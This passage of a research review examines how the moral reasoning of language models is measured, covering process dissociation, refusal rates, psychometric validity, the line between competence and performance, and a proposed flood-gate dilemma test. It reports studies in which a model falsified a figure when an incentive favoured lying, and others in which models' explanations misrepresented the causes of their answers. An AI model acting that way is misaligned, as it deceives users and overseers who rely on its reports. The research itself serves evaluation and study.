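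The CNI model handles the extreme cases better. If non-answers count as doing nothing, a model that never answers gets an N of 0 and an I of 1, so it appears reluctant to act rather than devoted to moral rules. Partial non-engagement is harder to detect. If a model with a C of 0.3, an N of 0.4 and an I of 0.5 declines half the questions in every version, its scores become about 0.15, 0.16 and 0.85. The equations fit these answers perfectly, so a researcher who relied on the fit would conclude that the model cares little about norms or consequences and strongly prefers inaction.

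Keshmirian and colleagues had to remove only 289 of 51,090 ratings as invalid, so non-engagement was not a serious problem in their study. It may be a problem elsewhere. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites refusal rates of nearly 30% when researchers give standard human questionnaires to major models. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), researchers recorded a refusal only if the model still declined to choose after they clarified the question. This separates a passing hesitation from a firm refusal, but the clarification also changes the prompt.

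If the model declines at random, excluding the non-answers would recover the correct scores in the fourth row of the process-dissociation table. It is safer to treat declining as a third response, much as Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer did when they let people skip a dilemma. Their interpretation of a skip may not apply to models, however. A person may skip because they cannot resolve a conflict, while a model may decline because a content filter reacted to the word "kill".

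### What researchers assume about the respondent

Human personality tests rely on people having fairly stable traits that affect their answers across situations. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the same model can show different personality traits when its instructions or the topic of conversation change. If this also happens with moral questionnaires, a model's score when given only the questionnaire may be a poor guide to the same model when a company has instructed it to act as a doctor's assistant. People's answers also vary with the setting, but a developer can rewrite a model's instructions far more easily than anyone can change a person's character.

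Researchers also need many respondents to discover which questions measure the same attitude. The Oxford scale's division into two groups of statements is based on the answers of 960 people. Marraffini and colleagues collected 540 answers from each model, but these show how one model responds, not how 540 respondents differ. Across the 11 models with usable scores for both groups of statements, the two scores correlate at about 0.3, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The models are not fully independent either, since many have similar training data and some come from the same developer.

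Ratings from the same discussion also depend on each other. Each copy reads the other's arguments and ratings before giving its own, so two ratings from one discussion provide less evidence than two from separate discussions. The preprint's main statistical model accounts for differences between dilemmas and their repetitions but not for this dependence, so its results probably look more certain than they are.

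Process dissociation can give misleading results when the test items are familiar. A model may recognise the crying-baby dilemma and give its usual answer, missing that the soldiers in this version threaten only forced labour. It would then answer both versions alike and get a U of 0, which looks like indifference to outcomes. A person who skims the story can make the same mistake, but is much less likely to have read hundreds of discussions of the original.

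Scores can be compared across conditions only if the questions measure the same thing in each. Keshmirian and colleagues asked the groups to reach a consensus and adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it, but did not ask this of models working alone. A change in ratings could therefore reflect a willingness to compromise, which neither the Oxford scale nor the CNI model measures.

Using the scores also means assuming that responses to different rules are similar enough to average, but Sauter and Schirmer found large differences. Spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule made models more likely to favour breaking it, by 10 percentage points for the rule against killing, 14 points for the rule against disabling someone, and less than one point for the rule against cheating. A single N for all these rules would hide the differences, as it can for people.

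A test may not measure the same thing in models as in people, even when a model's answers are internally consistent. Dorner and colleagues found that models' answers to related personality questions could agree closely and still not group into the five broad traits that the questions measure in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports two other studies in which models' answers also grouped differently from people's. It also describes research on a moral questionnaire in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 showed reasonable validity but low reliability, meaning that their scores related sensibly to another moral test but were not stable.

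### Using the scores as descriptions

Some human tests produce orderly results in language models. *MindShift* (2025) describes giving the MMPI, a long-established personality inventory, to models from the Qwen and Llama families. When prompts pushed large models strongly towards a trait, the scores moved in the expected direction at least 98% of the time. The inventory's paired questions, which detect inconsistent answering, also identified models whose results were untrustworthy. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 passed most of its tests of validity, with better results for the more capable models. Neither study tested process dissociation or the CNI model, but both are evidence that human questionnaires can produce more than noise in language models.

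Researchers can also use a score without attributing a motive to the model. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends treating results as a "provisional measurement profile under defined conditions". Read this way, a U of 0.40 means a model rejected harm 40 percentage points more often when the benefit was small. That is useful to know whether the difference comes from concern for people, imitation of human writing or something else. D is less suitable as a description because its formula assumes that outcomes take priority over rejection of harm. Reporting *r*₁, *r*₂ and the share of dilemmas the model declined would avoid that assumption.

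*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the 90 newer Oxford-style statements descriptively, to measure how similarly two models answer. This doesn't require a human average or a claim about either model's concern for others. However, two models could still appear morally similar because both tend to agree with statements.

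## What would show that a model reasons morally about a dilemma?

Percentages and scores describe a language model's answers but don't explain them. A model's answers can favor the sacrifice in Switch, oppose it in Footbridge and cite the doctrine of double effect for both verdicts simply because many trolley-problem discussions in its training data do the same. To show that a model reasons morally, we would need evidence that its verdicts depend on the morally relevant facts, including in cases nobody has written about.

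### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, discuss how to find evidence that a model reasons morally. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, explains the paper's central distinction between producing morally appropriate outputs (moral performance) and producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in concrete situations.

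Suppose two models advise a man not to lie to his wife, one because the lie would betray her trust and the other because texts about lying to a spouse usually express disapproval. If the man then explains that he is planning a surprise party, the first model has a reason to change its advice, but the second may still advise against lying. We therefore learn little about how a model will answer unfamiliar questions from its good answers to familiar ones, unless we know what produced those answers.

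Haas and colleagues describe several obstacles to measuring moral competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data that only look like moral reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) makes their point in terms of model architecture, which doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Another obstacle is that moral questions involve many considerations whose importance depends on context. For example, whether a lie is excusable can depend on whether it keeps a surprise party secret, but not on the day of the week. Finally, people and cultures legitimately disagree about morality, so there may be no single correct answer to test against.

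Haas and colleagues want to use adversarial questions to deal with imitation. The questions have to be new, because models have already absorbed the standard ones and the commentary on them, and they should invite the expected answer where it is wrong. One example is an unusual case of artificial insemination that complicates a family's relationships. A model that relied on word associations might condemn it as incest without checking whether anyone had done what makes incest wrong.

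They also recommend varying the details of a question, some morally relevant and some not, and repeating it in other wordings and formats. A competent model should respond to the relevant changes and ignore the others. This could provide better positive evidence than a single trick question, which a model might get right by luck, because a model that only imitates moral reasoning would have to produce the right pattern across all the versions.

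Disagreement is harder to account for when designing a test, and it is common in sacrificial dilemmas. A researcher can't call a model incompetent just because its verdicts ignore the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect, since someone trying impartially to maximise the good would ignore it too. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an initiative to develop culturally specific tests. Such tests would help with customs that vary between countries, but many disputes about trolley cases are between philosophers who share a culture.

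The *Nature* paper's definition of competence is also fairly undemanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that current models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Under the *Nature* paper's definition, a model could be competent without caring about anyone, as long as the right considerations determined its answers. May doesn't believe current systems are competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

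### Finding the facts that matter

A trolley story contains little except the facts that matter: how many people are on each track and what the agent would have to do. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do as well when they have to find such facts themselves.

Their first experiment used 12 short moral stories from published research. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to identify the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and say what further information would help. Twenty-two people without philosophical training answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of the five tasks.

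Raters judged GPT-4o's answers significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and no model's answers significantly worse on any task. GPT-4o's lead was modest. It was largest in identifying the relevant features, where the researchers' statistical model implies that raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time. Raters also disagreed a good deal. On average, 72% of them chose the more popular answer in a comparison, and a little over 60% would have done so if they had all chosen at random. The researchers had selected the best human answers, which favoured people, but raters may have rewarded fluent writing, which would have favoured the models.

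For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The researchers conclude that the usual tests overestimate models' moral reasoning because models don't have to do the hardest part, which is picking out the relevant features.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of the irrelevant details, because the scenarios were also new. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the published stories may have been in the models' training data, so the models could have done worse because the new scenarios were unfamiliar. Either explanation is a problem for tests that use trolley problems, which are famous and contain no irrelevant details. But the six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

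In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) kept each dilemma and a person's demographic identity the same, but either stated the identity or left the model to infer it. The rate of harmful decisions was 4.4 percentage points higher when the identity wasn't stated. The difference remained when models inferred the identity correctly, so it wasn't simply due to missing information. Stating the identity seems to make a model answer more carefully, perhaps because it makes the prompt look like a test of fairness.

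### Why judge reasons instead of verdicts?

Most researchers have tested whether models reach the same verdicts as people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning.

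Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake because reasonable people disagree about most difficult moral questions. Combining many people's answers doesn't solve the problem, because different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined verdicts can contradict one another even if each person is consistent. Kilov and colleagues earlier made a related comparison with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

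Snoswell and colleagues argue that we also don't demand that other people share our moral views, only that they be reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Others can predict what such an agent will do and cooperate with it, even when they disagree.

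Accepting and refusing are both acceptable in Footbridge, so a model should get neither credit nor blame for its verdict alone. Two models could both accept in Switch and refuse in Footbridge but give different explanations. In the first model's explanation, the man on the bridge would be a means to saving the others and the man on the track would not. In the second's, the number of lives decides both cases. A test of verdicts would give the models the same score, but only the first explanation fits the verdicts, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

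This approach has a weakness, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human argument and can produce a respectable reason for almost any verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* warns that good moral reasoning is hard to distinguish from rhetoric in defence of a conclusion. A test that graded only the quality of the reasons could therefore make the facsimile problem worse. Snoswell and colleagues want justifications to be accurate as well as good, meaning that they should identify what the verdict was actually based on. None of the 69 papers had checked whether justifications were accurate in this sense.

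### Do a model's reasons produce its verdicts?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between models' reasons and their choices. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. Other language models sorted the more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stage people reason from fear of punishment, at the fourth from respect for law and social order, and at the top two from abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people.

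The models' reasons sounded much the same across the dilemmas, but their choices varied. Nearly all the responses favored breaking a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and broken-promise cases, and nearly all favored following one in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They also report that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined a high-stage justification with a choice more typical of a lower stage.

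That combination can be coherent, because Kohlberg's stages classify kinds of reasons, and a person can argue from universal principles for turning the trolley or against it. A competent reasoner's choices should depend on the facts, so it is not suspicious that the choice depends mostly on the dilemma. Across the whole study, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the mismatches were concentrated in a few models. Almost every answer used high-minded language, so such language is poor evidence of reasoning. Kasat and colleagues concede that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to produce.

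A more direct method is to find out what caused an answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Kasat and colleagues cite Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent the causes of a model's answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. A model's intermediate reasoning therefore may not show why it accepted or refused a sacrifice.

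A model's judgment can also differ from its choice when it has an incentive to do wrong. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this in five small open models with 248 scenarios. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus if she reports less than 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. The model reads about Dana in one conversation and says what she should do, then in a separate conversation reads that it is Dana and makes the choice itself. One model, OLMo-3, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it acted as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

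OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Llama 3.1 showed a similar gap between judgment and action, but the study detected none in the other three models. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 and differed only in its later training. Whether a model acts on its judgment therefore depends at least partly on that later training.

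Models could reason before judging what Dana should do but had to act by giving a single letter, so some of the gap between judgment and action might come from having no chance to think. Reblitz-Richardson partly controlled for this by giving the models the same scenarios in the same format without the incentive. OLMo-3 contradicted its own judgment less often in those scenarios. However, having to answer at once might increase contradictions more when the incentive is present.

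When the two models reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices came closer to their judgments. But in a separate set of scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule. This result, from small models, doesn't fit well with Pfeffer and colleagues' suggestion that better reasoning leads models to count lives.

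Other models' stated intentions match their judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether it is right to report the crime or whether "you" report it, but only about half the time when asked whether people report it. They predicted reporting less often as the relationship became closer, and their explanations for those predictions often mentioned loyalty.

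This difference need not be an inconsistency, as the study calls it, because one can expect people to protect their friends and still think they should report them. The difference suggests that a model can recognise a consideration, such as loyalty, without giving it much weight in its own decision. The agreement between judgments and decisions is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model only has to state an intention when answering "Do you report it?", and the prompt offers no reward for staying silent, unlike the bonus Dana got for lying.

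### Do people meet the same standard?

People also give reasons that did not produce their verdicts. Most people in Cushman, Young and Hauser's study could not adequately explain why they judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, but nobody concludes from this that they made no moral judgment. If an inaccurate explanation shows that a language model is not reasoning morally, it should show the same about most people.

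A model may not need to describe its own reasoning accurately to show that it reasons morally. We know that people use the distinction between means and side effects because their ratings changed when researchers changed only whether the harm was a means or a side effect. That evidence didn't depend on people's explanations, so researchers can run the same test on a model, whatever reasons it gives.

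But there is reason to be more suspicious of a model's explanation than a person's. A person who explains well why Footbridge differs from Switch has probably understood the two cases, because few people have a ready-made explanation to repeat, whereas a model has many. Models can also fail in ways that a person with the same views would not. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to an identical question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. And since one model can advise a very large number of people, it could repeat a mistake many times that would matter little if a single adviser made it. These are reasons to demand more evidence from models before relying on them, even if people don't reason especially well.

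*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to measure competence by structural conditions instead of comparison with a human baseline. Snoswell and colleagues offer a standard that could apply to both people and models. Drawing on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, they argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. Whether a reason caused the first verdict then matters less than whether the agent applies it to later ones. Other people can still rely on someone who invents a principle after reaching a verdict, as long as that person follows it from then on.

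### A test with new stories

Suppose an engineer controls a gate on a flood channel, and a surge of water is heading for a village. If she opens the gate, the water will run down a side channel and drown a worker who can't get out. The side channel leads back to the village, but a barrier at its end can hold the water. In one version, a sensor closes the barrier when the water rises, so the worker's death is a side effect. In the other, the sensor closes the barrier only if it detects a person in the water, so the worker's presence is a means of saving the village. The engineer does the same thing in both versions, much as the agent does in Switch and Loop.

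The village has 0, 2, 5 or 500 people in it, and they are either strangers to the engineer or her old neighbours. The wording also varies. The question is either "Is it acceptable for her to open the gate?" or "Would it be wrong for her to open the gate?", and either "yes" or "no" comes first in the answer options. The prompt either states the worker's role outright or describes the sensor so that the model has to work out the role.

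There are 14 combinations of facts, because an empty village has no residents who could be strangers or neighbours. With eight wordings each, that makes 112 prompts per story. The peculiarities of a single flood story could affect the answers, so the researchers write ten stories with the same structure. They collect ten answers to each prompt, for a total of 11,200 answers per model. They record a failure to engage with the dilemma as a separate response. Each prompt starts a new conversation so that one answer can't affect the next.

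The table shows what several explanations predict.

| Explanation | More lives at stake | Death becomes a means | Neighbours instead of strangers | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximisation | Refuses at 0, accepts from 2 | No change | No change | No change |
| Rule against using people | Accepts side-effect deaths once enough lives are at stake; may never accept deaths as a means | Much less acceptance | No change | No change |
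| Everyday weighing, with favouritism | Acceptance rises gradually | Somewhat less acceptance | More acceptance | No change |
| Rule rejection without concern for the villagers | Accepts at every number, even 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| Bias towards answering "no" | No change | No change | No change | Verdict reverses with the question |
| Imitation of familiar cases | Follows the numbers if the story resembles a trolley case | Less acceptance only if the prompt states the worker's role | Hard to predict | Large changes |

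Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns. Suppose that, with five lives at stake, a model accepts 80% of the side-effect deaths and 30% of the deaths as a means when asked whether opening the gate is acceptable. When asked whether it would be wrong, the model accepts 60% and 10%. The wording shifts acceptance by 20 percentage points, so neither set of figures is the model's "true" rate. But the difference between side effects and means is 50 points under both wordings, which is good evidence that the verdict depends on the worker's role. If that difference had appeared under only one wording, the researchers could not draw this conclusion. They need to test both because rewording the prompt greatly changed some models' verdicts in Himmelreich's experiment.

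The same stories can test whether a model's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives. After each verdict, the researchers ask for the main reason and choose another version of the story in which that reason no longer applies. If a model refuses because the engineer would be using the worker, it should be more willing to accept the action when the worker's death is only a side effect. The researchers should ask the second question in a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer might adjust the second just to be consistent. They then count how often the stated reason predicts the next verdict. Kasat and colleagues also suggest including pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded response conflicts with the right action, to detect models that are swayed by how a response sounds.

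Even a perfectly orderly set of answers would not show whether a model was applying an absolute rule against killing or a preference for inaction, because the engineer always has to act to open the gate. Further versions, in which the gate opens by itself unless the engineer stops it, could separate the two.

A model that matched the first row would treat strangers and neighbours alike and accept the sacrifice whenever it saved more lives. An impartial maximiser would answer this way, but developers could produce the same answers by training a model to avoid favouritism and compare numbers. The test could show which facts the model's verdicts depend on without showing that the model cares what happens to the villagers.

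The results also could not show whether impartial maximisation is better than a rule against using people. A model could count as competent with either, because both produce orderly answers that respond to considerations many philosophers take seriously.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that a model imitates moral reasoning well enough to handle new stories. If its verdicts followed the relevant facts in every version, the model would be close to meeting the *Nature* paper's definition of competence, and it is not obvious what further behaviour could show that it was imitating. Kasat and colleagues think researchers would need to examine a model's internal representations to settle such questions. Anyone who relies on behaviour alone will have to keep writing new stories, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models.
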